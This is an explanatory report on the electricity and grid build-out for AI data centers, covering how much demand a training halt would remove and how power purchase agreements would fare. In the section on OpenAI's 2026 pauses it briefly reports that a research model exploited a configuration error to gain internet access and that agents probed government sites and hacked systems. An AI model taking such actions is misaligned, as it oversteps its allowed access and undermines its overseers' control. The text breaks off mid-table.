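# Power plants and grid capacity built for AI data centers under a training halt

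## What is being built for AI and why a training halt raises the question

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips. The biggest draw as much electricity as a city. To supply them, AI companies, cloud providers and their suppliers have bought the future output of power plants, ordered gas turbines, backed the restart of closed nuclear reactors and applied for new grid connections. Much of this takes years to deliver, and most of it pays off only if someone keeps using it for decades.

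A training halt would put that long use in doubt. Such a halt is a voluntary or compulsory stop to training AI models more capable than those that exist. Running existing models to answer requests or do work (inference) could continue. A halt might be short (about six months), medium (about two years) or long (about ten years). The length matters because a delay that hardly affects the owner of a transmission line can outlast the working life of a chip.

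### From the power plant to the chip

A transformer beside a power plant raises the voltage of the plant's electricity so that it can travel far with small losses. High-voltage transmission lines carry the electricity to a substation, where other transformers lower the voltage again. It then enters the data center and passes through switchgear and backup batteries to the racks of servers that hold the chips. Some of the electricity also runs the cooling. The racks have changed fastest. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 one rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

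Every link between the power plant and the chips has to be in place. A finished data center can't run its chips until it has a substation, and a power plant needs a line to sell its output. Some developers need fewer of these links because they use on-site generation, which means plants (usually gas-fired) that supply the data center directly, with or without a grid connection.

Power is the rate at which a customer draws electricity at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Utilities call that draw the customer's load. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A data center with 100 MW of capacity that runs at two-thirds of it, which *Mapped* (Sergent, 2026) gives as typical, draws 67 MW on average and uses about 584,000 MWh a year. The generator that supplies it sells mostly energy, but the grid company has to build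 lines and substations for the full 100 MW, and those cost the same whether the chips are busy or idle. A halt could therefore halve a data center's energy use without reducing the cost of the lines and substations that serve it.

Who bears the loss when a customer disappears depends on who owns the power plant. A regulated utility has a monopoly in its territory, and its regulator lets it recover approved investment costs, plus a return for shareholders, through the bills of its ratepayers, including households. A new plant in Georgia, for instance, can stay on those bills for decades. A merchant generator has no ratepayers and relies on market sales and contracts, as most power plants in Texas do. If revenue falls short, its shareholders and lenders take the loss. To limit that risk, it seeks a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract under which a buyer, often a technology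 company, takes its output at agreed terms. Both arrangements can exist in the same state, since regulated companies own the transmission lines even in Texas. Under either arrangement, the part of an investment that its remaining revenue can no longer repay is called a stranded cost.

### Assets that last five years and assets that last fifty

The best recent figures on lead times are for the data centers themselves. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that a large project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude the earlier time spent finding and permitting land, and individual projects can differ widely from them. For example, OpenAI energized the first 147 MW of its Stargate site in Abilene,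 Texas, in thirteen months.

The table compares the data-center estimates with those for other parts of the chain. The other rows are rough ranges based on industry experience up to about 2025, not survey results, and an individual order can fall well outside them.

| Asset | From order or approval to operation | Working life |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Several months to about a year | 4–6 years |
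| Data center | About 2 years in the US, 3.5 in Germany (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | 12 years in the same authors' model; the building itself can stand for decades |
| Large transformer | 2–4 years | 30–40 years |
| Large gas turbine | 3–7 years | 25–40 years |
| Reactor restart | 3–5 years | 20 years or more, if the license allows |
| New large reactor | 10 years or more | 60–80 years |
| Long transmission line | 5–10 years or more | 40 years or more |

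A chip bought today may be near the end of its life by the time a turbine ordered the same day starts running. A company that signs a twenty-year power purchase agreement to power chips that last five years is betting that it, or somebody else, will buy three more generations of chips for the same site. As long as each generation of models needs more computing than the last, the bet looks safe, and nobody has to think hard about what would happen to the plant without them. A training halt removes one of the main reasons to buy the next generation of chips.

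A six-month halt is shorter than almost every lead time in the table, so a buyer who canceled a turbine or transformer because of one would probably regret it. A two-year halt would last about as long as it takes to build one American data center. A ten-year halt would outlast two generations of chips, but a transformer that entered service at the start would still have most of its working life left at the end.

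Companies committed to such long-lived assets so early mostly because waiting would cost them more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life cycle. In that model, a one-year delay costs a US facility about $550 million, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. Since doubling the price adds an amount equal to the original bill, electricity must cost the owner about a twentieth of what the facility is worth. Such buyers will overpay for power and sign for more than they are sure to need. They may also be slow to give it up in a halt, since keeping it costs little compared with joining the back of the line later. The model rests largely on public data, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues call its conclusions tentative, but delay would have to cost far less than they estimate before the price of power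 mattered more to companies than speed.

### How much is operating, and how much is only announced

Headline figures for the build-out mix four kinds of capacity: operating, under construction, contracted, and announced. These amounts differ enormously.

Data centers now operating worldwide use 485 terawatt-hours of electricity a year (a terawatt-hour is a million MWh), according to IEA figures reported by Enlit, an energy trade outlet. That is an average draw of about 55 GW. AI-focused sites account for roughly a third of it, or some 18 GW. By 2030, the IEA expects total use to reach 950 terawatt-hours and use at AI-focused sites to triple.

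Counts of US data-center capacity vary with what they include. The market-intelligence company Cleanview lists 13.2 GW of operating data centers, according to Sergent. That is surely too low for the whole country, because American sites would draw 18 GW on average if they used even a third of the world's data-center electricity. The property firm CBRE put the primary US markets alone at 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026, with a vacancy rate of 1.4% (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). The vacancy rate may be more relevant to a halt, because it means that almost no finished space was waiting for a tenant.

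Much less is being built than has been announced. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate found that nearly 6 GW of data center capacity had come online worldwide in 2025 and that another 5 GW due in 2026 was under construction. Up to 11 GW more was due in 2026 but showed no sign of building work, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Even by June, only half of the US capacity due that year was under construction, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in the Russian trade site ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026). IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) counts 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States.

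Contracted capacity is the hardest of the four to measure because most of the contracts are private, but spending and equipment orders give some idea of it. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the agency expected a further 75% rise in 2026, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. That would bring the total to about $700 billion, close to the $670 billion (about 2% of US economic output) that Phillips-Robins and colleagues give for America's biggest technology companies. Most of this money buys chips and other computing equipment, so it is a poor guide to how many gigawatts of power companies have contracted. Orders of gas turbines for data centers are a better guide, and they rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

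The planned American sites on Cleanview's list would raise its national total from 13.2 GW to more than 90 GW, though Sergent doubts that developers will build them all, and about 450 projects have no completion date. Martos, in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counts 378 GW of gas-fired capacity in development across the country, a 50% jump that she attributes to data centers. Developers will not build all of that either. *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports its figure second-hand, so the figure deserves caution, but it fits the other evidence that developers will build less than they have announced.

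Interconnection queues are especially misleading. Interconnection is the study, agreement and equipment by which a plant or a large customer joins the grid, and the queue is the list of those waiting for it. Suppose a developer wants one 1 GW campus but does not know which utility can serve it first, so it applies in three places and builds in one. The three queues together show 3 GW. If the developer also proposes a gas plant for the site, the generation statistics show another gigawatt. In Texas, connection requests exceed five times the state's existing electricity supply, and EconoTimes notes that some of the applicants are weighing several sites. Adding up queues would therefore greatly overestimate what a halt would strand. Most queued projects would cost very little to abandon, and the serious losses would be in what companies have contracted for and begun to build.

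Wilden (2026), in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*, reports that Bank of America analysts project data-center demand will exceed the capacity utilities plan to add by more than 100 GW through 2030. If they are even half right, lower demand would first shrink that gap, and plants would stand idle only after it had closed. The projection depends on how much of the announced demand is real, which the queues don't show.

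### Why people are discussing a halt

Until 2026 a training halt was mostly a demand from campaigners and some researchers. On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to stop now (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower gains in capability but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules, according to their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill faces long odds in Congress (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie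 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). In the November midterms, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers went against the industry, and the governor of Texas lost to a challenger who had campaigned for a moratorium on building them (Krueger, *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, 2026). Krueger, who campaigns for a pause on AI, reads the result as a vote for one, but the ballot measures fit a simpler explanation, that voters dislike high power bills and large construction sites. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Even so, Anthropic has put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the decision StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

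A moratorium on data centers stops new sites but lets companies keep training on the ones they have. A training halt leaves the sites, turbines and power lines in place and removes one of their uses, so the two policies have nearly opposite effects on the power system. How much electricity demand would fall under a halt depends on its design. Some proposals, such as *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would keep chips running by moving them from research to serving customers.

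### The overhang, and three fates for the power

A common objection to a training halt is that AI progress would jump suddenly when the halt ended. Chip factories would keep producing during the halt, so unused computing capacity, known as a compute overhang, would build up. Afterward, developers could train on all of it at once and quickly make up much of the progress they had missed.

Power matters to a training halt because chips can't train models without it. The amount of training that could run on the first day after a halt depends on energized capacity, meaning data center sites with a working power supply and a grid or on-site connection, with or without chips in them. Chips can arrive within about a year of an order. A substation, turbine or power line takes longer, often much longer, so the energized capacity available when the halt ends could limit the jump in training more tightly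 than the number of chips.

How much power capacity would be waiting at the end of a halt depends on what happens to each commitment in the meantime. The buyer may cancel it, giving up a turbine order or leaving a contract before the plant is built, usually for a fee. The owner may instead sell the capacity or its output to other users. Location helps with this, because 19 of the 21 large American sites under construction lie within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to the IEA, and other customers there need electricity too. Or someone may pay to keep the connection live and the plant able to start. This could be an AI company that expects the halt to end, a government, or the ratepayers of a utility whose large-load tariff (its special terms for very large customers) did not ensure that those customers would cover the cost.

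The cheapest outcome for the public may not be the one that makes a halt most effective. If factories and households take over the power built for AI, that power is no longer available for AI when training resumes, which shrinks the overhang and spares ratepayers a stranded cost. If the power is kept available for AI instead, the overhang remains, and ratepayers bear the cost unless the AI companies pay it.

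## How much electricity demand a training halt would remove

A training halt would remove between none and about half of a leading AI company's electricity demand. The amount would depend mainly on whether the company put its training chips to other uses. A chip that answers customers' requests draws roughly as much power as one that trains a model, so if the company reassigned every chip, its demand would hardly change.

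### From idle chips to megawatts

Suppose a data center has a load L before the halt and uses a share s of it for training and research. The remaining share, 1 − s, goes to inference and carries on as before. The company moves a part r of its training chips to inference and leaves the others switched on but idle, drawing a fraction i of their full power. The new load is then:

load after the halt = L × [(1 − s) + s × (r + (1 − r) × i)]

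Subtracting this from L gives a shorter expression for the demand removed, L × s × (1 − r) × (1 − i).

In a hypothetical example, a 1,000 MW site uses 60% of its power for training and research (s = 0.6), and its idle chips draw a fifth of their full power (i = 0.2). Before the halt, 600 MW goes to training and research and 400 MW to inference. If the company moves none of the training and research chips to inference, their load falls to 120 MW and the site draws 520 MW. If it moves half of them, the site draws 760 MW, and if it moves them all, the site still draws 1,000 MW.

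The value of i is an engineering rule of thumb. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts when working and about a tenth of that when idle. The fans, memory and network equipment around it also keep drawing power, so an idle server uses perhaps 10% to 30% of its maximum. An owner who expected a long wait could switch the servers off, which would reduce the example site's demand to about 400 MW.

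The 1,000 MW result is probably a little high. Training keeps chips near full power day and night, while customers send fewer requests at some hours. If the reassigned chips averaged 80% of their former draw, the site would average 880 MW even with every chip in use. The grid company would still have to plan for the full 1,000 MW at busy hours.

### How companies divide their computing

The best public estimates of s come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing power (compute) about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. Research and development took the larger share in 2024, when OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Those figures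 make s about 0.7. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that research and training still took most of Anthropic's compute budget in 2025. A value of 0.6 is therefore reasonable for 2025, but it may already be too high, since both companies have gained many paying customers in 2026.

A halt might not cover all the computing included in s. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and only a minority to the final training runs for its released models. If a rule banned only final runs, and those made up a third of the 600 MW in the example, it would idle 200 MW of chips and the site would still draw 840 MW. Enforcement would also be difficult, because much of modern training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to the results. Most of the computing goes into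 running the model, which a power meter can't distinguish from serving a customer.

A company's overall split between training and serving customers is also a poor guide to any one site. A company that divides its compute evenly might train at one campus and serve customers from another. If it reassigned no chips, a 1,000 MW campus used only for training would drop to 200 MW while the other campus stayed at full load. The utility serving the training campus would lose much more demand than if that campus matched the company average.

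The immediate effect worldwide would be modest. Epoch AI's central estimates for five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) total the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share, 1.7 million, corresponded to 1.9 GW of power capacity. At the same ratio, all five had nearly 7 GW. If half of that capacity went to research and training, and none of those chips were put to other use, a halt would remove about 2.7 GW. That is 5% of the 55 GW that the world's data centers draw on average, or 15% of the draw of AI-focused sites. The estimate is rough because it leaves out cooling and applies OpenAI's share for research and training to companies that may divide their compute quite differently.

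The world's other AI chips mostly do work that a halt would not forbid. The same five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements, generate images or run models that anyone can download. But the leading companies' share is growing. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If half of that capacity goes to research and training, a halt starting now could remove 4 to 5 GW of demand from those two companies alone.

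### Five designs for a halt

The simplest design comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy for it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute on inference for outside customers, which would prevent them from running models for their own research. A company could comply by finding customers for its training chips or, unless the rule also penalized idleness, by leaving them idle. The example site would draw 1,000 MW if those chips served customers and 520 MW if they sat idle. Lifland and colleagues see the ban as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under other limits.

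One such limit sets minimum shares of compute for certain uses. In the proposal's example, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, and could use the remaining 5% for anything. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research so that it could not hide work on capabilities, and auditors inside the companies would check the shares. The example site would need new customers for 300 MW of chips, half as many as under the all-inference rule, and the other 300 MW could stay in research.

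If the company found no new customers, it would have to shrink its other work until the existing 400 MW of inference made up 70% of the total. It could then run 571 MW of chips, assuming that auditors count only chips in use. The other 429 MW would sit idle and draw 86 MW, for a site load of about 660 MW. Even in this worst case, minimum shares would therefore reduce power demand less than a full ban.

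Lifland and colleagues also describe looser rules that would leave almost every chip running. One would let companies automate their research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Another would cap the risk a company may impose, as judged by outside assessors. Lifland and colleagues note that this cap could lead companies to agree on safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. Such a policy slows AI development but could increase its electricity use.

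Krueger, the pause campaigner, wants a "hardwired" pause, a plan developed with a team of 26 researchers. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make inference-only chips that can run only approved models. These would also replace the chips already in data centers. Governments could find and control more than 99.9% of those existing chips, according to the team's analysis. The effect on power would depend on the order of replacement. If the example site gave up its training chips before the new ones arrived, its load would fall to 400 MW. If the new chips came first, the load would barely change. New chip designs commonly take two to three years to reach mass production, so many data centers due to open in the meantime would have power but no chips. The hardwired pause could therefore reduce planned growth sooner and more sharply than it reduced existing load.

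The Sanders–Casar bill's effect on electricity demand is harder to estimate. The bill would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill on September 3. The effect on electricity would depend mostly on how the law defines advanced development. Demand at the example site would fall no lower than about 840 MW if the definition covered only large training runs, but could fall to 520 MW if it covered all research on new models. The pause as announced would apply to development, so companies could presumably keep serving customers with their existing models and reassign their chips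 as they liked.

The bill's "temporary" pause could also last longer than the word suggests. The bill would create a new cabinet-level agency, according to the government-technology outlet MeriTalk, and new agencies are slow to write rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. A similar pace would turn the pause into a medium halt of two to three years. The permanent ban matters more than the pause to someone signing a twenty-year power contract, because it would still limit what companies could train after the pause ended.

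Unlike all of these, a moratorium on building data centers would stop only the growth in load. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a bill that would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes an AI safety law. Under such a law, or the state moratorium that the governor-elect of Texas campaigned for, the example site would keep drawing 1,000 MW. Companies would have to fit training and inference into the power they already had, and existing grid connections would become more valuable.

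The table shows illustrative results for the 1,000 MW site. The lower figures assume that none of the freed chips are put to other uses, and the higher figures assume that all of them are.

| Design | Lowest load | Highest load | Effect on new data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute on outside inference | 520 MW | 1,000 MW | Allowed, but less needed |
| Minimum shares for inference and safety | 660 MW | 1,000 MW | Allowed, but less needed |
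| Hardwired pause | 400 MW while replacements are missing | 1,000 MW | Delayed until inference-only chips arrive |
| Sanders–Casar pause | 520 MW under a broad definition | 1,000 MW | Allowed, but less needed |
| Moratorium on building | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | Stopped |

### Whether customers would take the freed chips

The range in the table is wide because nobody knows how large r would be. Current AI chips can both train and run models, so the hardware would not prevent a switch to inference. To fill every chip, inference would have to grow to 2.5 times its former level at the example site, and double at a company with an even split between training and inference.

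Recent demand has been strong enough to absorb the chips that a training halt would free. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which attributes the rise mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI had built for its own models, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. A halt would require something close to this on a larger scale, with training sites going to companies that have more demand than their own chips can serve. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, which means it doubles in six to eight months. If inference grew at the same pace, a company that had split its chips evenly between training and inference would fill the freed chips in well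 under a year.

Electricity is cheap compared with what a chip earns in rent, which is another reason to expect r to be high. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.5 kilowatts, or 1.7 with cooling, which costs about 12 cents an hour at an illustrative 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same chip rented for an estimated $2 or slightly more an hour in 2024, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Because the owner has already paid for the chip, renting it out at almost any price above the cost of power is better than leaving it idle. Rental prices could fall by nine-tenths and the owner would still gain by running it, so a glut of chips would reduce the owner's income long before it reduced the load. At lower prices, research groups, smaller AI companies and customers with low-value work would take up much of the capacity, provided the rules allowed them to use it.

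This argument is weaker for a long halt. Much of the recent growth in demand came from better models, particularly ones that can write software and carry out long tasks, and a halt would stop new ones from arriving. Businesses could still find more uses for existing models for some time, since many have barely begun to adopt them. But inference keeps getting more efficient. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before. If that continued, customers would have to ask for about 80% more work every year to keep the same amount of computing capacity busy. Some of the gain came from newer chips, so efficiency on existing chips would rise more slowly.

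Most freed chips would probably be back in use within months, at lower prices. It is much less certain that they would stay in use after a year or two.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has twice paused some of its training, which offers a small test of a halt. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and continued smaller ones. The September pause was shorter and broader, and came after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI announced it on September 25 and resumed training on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*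 (2026) reported that ChatGPT and the company's public API kept running throughout.

The effect on power use is unknown, since neither OpenAI's August account nor the Reuters report gives a figure. For the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the formula gives a maximum reduction of 0.76 GW, assuming an even split and an idle draw of 20%. OpenAI has grown since then, which raises the maximum, but the real reduction was probably far smaller because OpenAI did not stop all of its research.

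Safety work during a training halt also needs chips. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, an exercise that OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes as high-compute. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. The company also decided to begin a new training run instead of restarting the one involved in the September incident, according to 北京商报, so it will have to repeat work that had already used electricity. Over a full year, a brief pause like this could increase a company's electricity use.

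Short pauses may become routine. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped some of its training around the beginning of September. A utility would have no reason to change its plans over a pause of a week or two. These cases are also weak evidence about an industry-wide halt, in which all the leading companies would be looking for new customers at the same time.

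### Existing load and planned growth

A halt would reduce the power that companies plan to use much more than the power they use now. OpenAI has forecast internally that its capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an illustration. Suppose a halt begins in January 2027, when OpenAI has 5.5 GW, half of it used for inference. Without a halt, suppose its capacity would grow by 6.5 GW during 2027 and half would still go to inference at the end of the year, so inference would grow from 2.75 GW to 6 GW. With a halt, the 2.75 GW of training chips could move to inference, and the company would need only 0.5 GW of new capacity to serve every customer it had planned for.

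In this example, the existing load does not fall, but more than 90% of the year's growth is no longer needed. This result depends on the assumed split and on customers arriving as planned. If fewer came, OpenAI would need no new capacity, and some of its existing chips would also go idle. Most of the sites due to open in 2027 are already under construction, so power equipment would keep arriving for chips the company no longer needed to buy.

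A moratorium on building would remove all 6.5 GW of that growth but leave the company short of power, while a training halt would leave it with more than it needed. The owner of a half-built substation would therefore have eager buyers once a moratorium was lifted, but might have to search for buyers during a halt.

During a short halt of six months, load could drop by about half at a mixed site like the example, or by as much as 80% at a campus used only for training. It would then recover as companies reassigned chips. Some companies might leave their chips unassigned and use the time for safety tests, maintenance and upgrades. Few would change their plans for new sites, because equipment has long lead times.

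Two years into a halt, total electricity load would probably still be rising because existing models would keep gaining users, but it would be rising more slowly than utilities had forecast. Most of the chips freed from training would be serving customers by then, but data centers under construction when the halt began would also be finished, and inference would have to fill both. Companies would probably delay the sites they had not begun.

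The formula is not useful for a ten-year halt because it assumes the chips stay the same. Over ten years the owner would replace them about twice, and the load would depend on how many new ones the remaining business could justify. Suppose AI work at the example site grew by 20% a year while the work done per unit of electricity improved by 30% a year. The load would fall from 1,000 MW to about 450 MW in ten years, even with every chip in use. If the work grew by 30% a year and efficiency improved by 20%, the load would rise to more than 2,200 MW. These rates are illustrative too, but either pair is plausible, and a utility would have to choose between them when deciding whether to build a plant.

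## Power purchase agreements when the buyer no longer needs the power

A training halt would rarely release a buyer from a power purchase agreement. The buyer would usually still owe the generator the difference between the contract price and what the power could sell for elsewhere. Whether the generator collected that money would depend on who the buyer was.

### Physical and financial contracts

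Under a physical PPA, the generator delivers electricity to an agreed point on the grid or straight to the buyer's site, and the buyer pays the contract price for it. Under a financial PPA, the generator sells its output on the market, the buyer gets its electricity from a local supplier, and the two settle the difference between a fixed price and the market price. If the fixed price is $100 per MWh and the market price is $60, the buyer pays the generator $40. If the market price rises to $120, the generator pays the buyer $20. Either way, the generator ends up with $100 per MWh, and the buyer pays a total of about $100 for each MWh it uses.

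A buyer that closes its data center no longer pays the $60 electricity bill, but it still owes the generator $40 for every MWh the plant produces. A buyer with a physical contract loses the same $40 if it resells the power at $60. It must also find someone to take the electricity and may need a license to sell it.

Many physical contracts also have take-or-pay terms, which make the buyer pay for a minimum quantity even if it uses less. In the strictest version, the buyer pays the full $100 for every MWh it falls short of the minimum, even if the generator sells that electricity to someone else. A milder version credits the buyer with what the generator could earn on the market, which reduces the cost to $40 per MWh.

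### Amazon's contract with Talen

Amazon's contract with Talen, a merchant generator, resembles the milder version. In June 2025 Talen Energy (2025) announced that it would supply Amazon's cloud business with up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania through 2042. The contract is worth about $18 billion over 17 years, according to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*. Deliveries should reach 840 to 1,200 MW by 2029 and 1,680 to 1,920 MW by 2032, depending on how fast Amazon builds. Amazon must also buy minimum amounts that rise over the same period. If it falls short, it pays Talen compensation based on the gap between the contract and market prices, up to a cap.

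Talen expects up to $1.4 billion a year from the contract at its full volume of 16.8 million MWh a year, or about $83 per MWh. If the market price were $50 and Amazon took nothing in a year when its minimum was the full amount, Amazon would owe the difference, about $555 million, unless the cap reduced the bill. Talen could still make money selling the power at $50, because Susquehanna's all-in cost was about $27 per MWh in 2025, according to Talen Energy's annual report. The plant would therefore almost certainly keep running through a halt, and Talen's shareholders would bear any loss above the cap.

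The gradual increase in deliveries gives Amazon some flexibility. A two-year halt that began now would end before 2029, and Amazon could build at the slower pace the contract allows. A ten-year halt would last well past 2032, and Amazon would need another use for nearly all the power.

Amazon gave up a low-cost way to limit its purchases when it signed the new contract. The first version supplied a campus beside the plant, with minimum purchases that rose in steps of 120 MW, according to World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company*. Amazon could have stopped at 480 MW. Federal regulators refused to let the direct connection to the campus grow, so the companies agreed to send the power through the grid instead. Amazon can now use it at any of its sites in Pennsylvania, which would help if a halt emptied one campus while others stayed busy.

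Vistra, another merchant generator, has similar 20-year agreements to sell up to 1,200 MW to Amazon and more than 2,600 MW to Meta, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. Most of that power comes from existing plants. Microsoft's contract for the Crane reactor in Pennsylvania is riskier for the generator, which has to spend heavily on restarting the reactor before it can sell any power.

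### Whether a halt would excuse the buyer

A buyer's lawyers would probably try three arguments. The first relies on a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from performing if an event outside its control prevents it from doing so. The second relies on a change-in-law clause, which sets out who bears the cost when new legislation affects the deal. The third is frustration, a doctrine that lets courts excuse a buyer when an unexpected event has made what it is paying for worthless, even if the contract does not mention such an event.

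A dispute over coal shows how hard these arguments are to win. In 1978 the Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO) agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years from a mine in Wyoming. The price started at $24 a ton and had risen to $44 by 1985. By then NIPSCO could buy electricity from neighboring utilities for less than it cost to generate its own from the coal. Its regulator told it to do so wherever possible and would not let it charge customers for the more expensive coal. NIPSCO stopped taking deliveries and asked a court to excuse it from the contract. The jury awarded the mine's owners $181 million, and a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, upheld the award.

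NIPSCO's contract had a broad force majeure clause that covered government orders that "wholly or partly" prevented the company from using the coal. But Posner, writing for the court in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.* (1986), explained that the regulator's orders had only stopped NIPSCO from passing its loss on to customers, not from burning the coal. NIPSCO's frustration defense also failed, because a fixed-price contract puts the risk of falling prices on the buyer, even when government action causes the fall. Posner added that an order to close a plant over a safety or pollution hazard would have been "a true case of force majeure."

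A company that halted training voluntarily would have the weakest case for being excused from the agreement, since it could hardly argue that its own decision was outside its control. The same would probably be true if all the leading companies agreed to stop together.

An order against training would be outside the buyer's control, but the buyer could still take the electricity and either run existing models with it or resell it. Like NIPSCO, the buyer would have lost a profitable use for something it had agreed to buy. A buyer whose contract allowed delivery only to one training campus would have a somewhat better argument, though the chips there could still serve customers.

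An order to shut data centers most resembles Posner's closed plant. A buyer with a broad force majeure clause and a single delivery point might not have to pay while the order lasted. Amazon would have a weaker case, since it can send Talen's power to other sites in Pennsylvania. A buyer with a financial PPA would have almost no case, because it does not need an open data center to settle a price difference. Standard terms for wholesale power in the United States rule out force majeure claims based only on the buyer's inability to use or resell the power at a profit.

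Frustration will be harder to argue for contracts signed from now on, because a halt is no longer unexpected. When Anthropic was fighting a US export control in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors in AI companies should have seen government intervention coming. A judge could take the same view of a buyer that signed a PPA after bills to pause AI development reached Congress. Force majeure clauses can be less strict. Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Decision Likely to Affect COVID-19-Related Disputes* (2020) describes a ruling that such a clause may cover foreseeable events if it does not mention foreseeability.

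Change-in-law clauses usually deal with taxes, environmental rules and market rules that make power more expensive to produce or deliver. They seldom cover a law that limits what the buyer does with the power. A buyer could negotiate an explicit right to end the contract if a government banned training, but the generator would want a higher price. If the buyer's exit would cost the generator $40 per MWh and the generator put the chance of a ban at one in ten, it might ask for about $4 more per MWh. Many buyers could afford that, since electricity is only about a twentieth of what an AI data center is worth.

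The NIPSCO ruling applied Indiana law, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it, and the wording of each contract matters. But American courts generally refuse to excuse a buyer just because the deal has become a bad one.

### What it costs to leave

A buyer that can't get out on legal grounds can pay to end the contract. The usual formula for the payment is:

termination payment = (contract price − market price) × remaining output, discounted to its value today

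Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $100 per MWh for 20 years for the output of an 800 MW plant that runs at 90% of its capacity on average. The plant produces about 6.3 million MWh a year. If the market price is $60 when the buyer leaves, the generator loses $40 on each MWh, or about $252 million a year. That adds up to about $5 billion over 20 years. Because later payments are worth less today, the present value of the loss is about $2.5 billion at a discount rate of 8%.

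The payment is very sensitive to the market price:

| Market price per MWh | Difference per year | Value today over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | Buyer owes $378 million | Buyer owes $3.7 billion |
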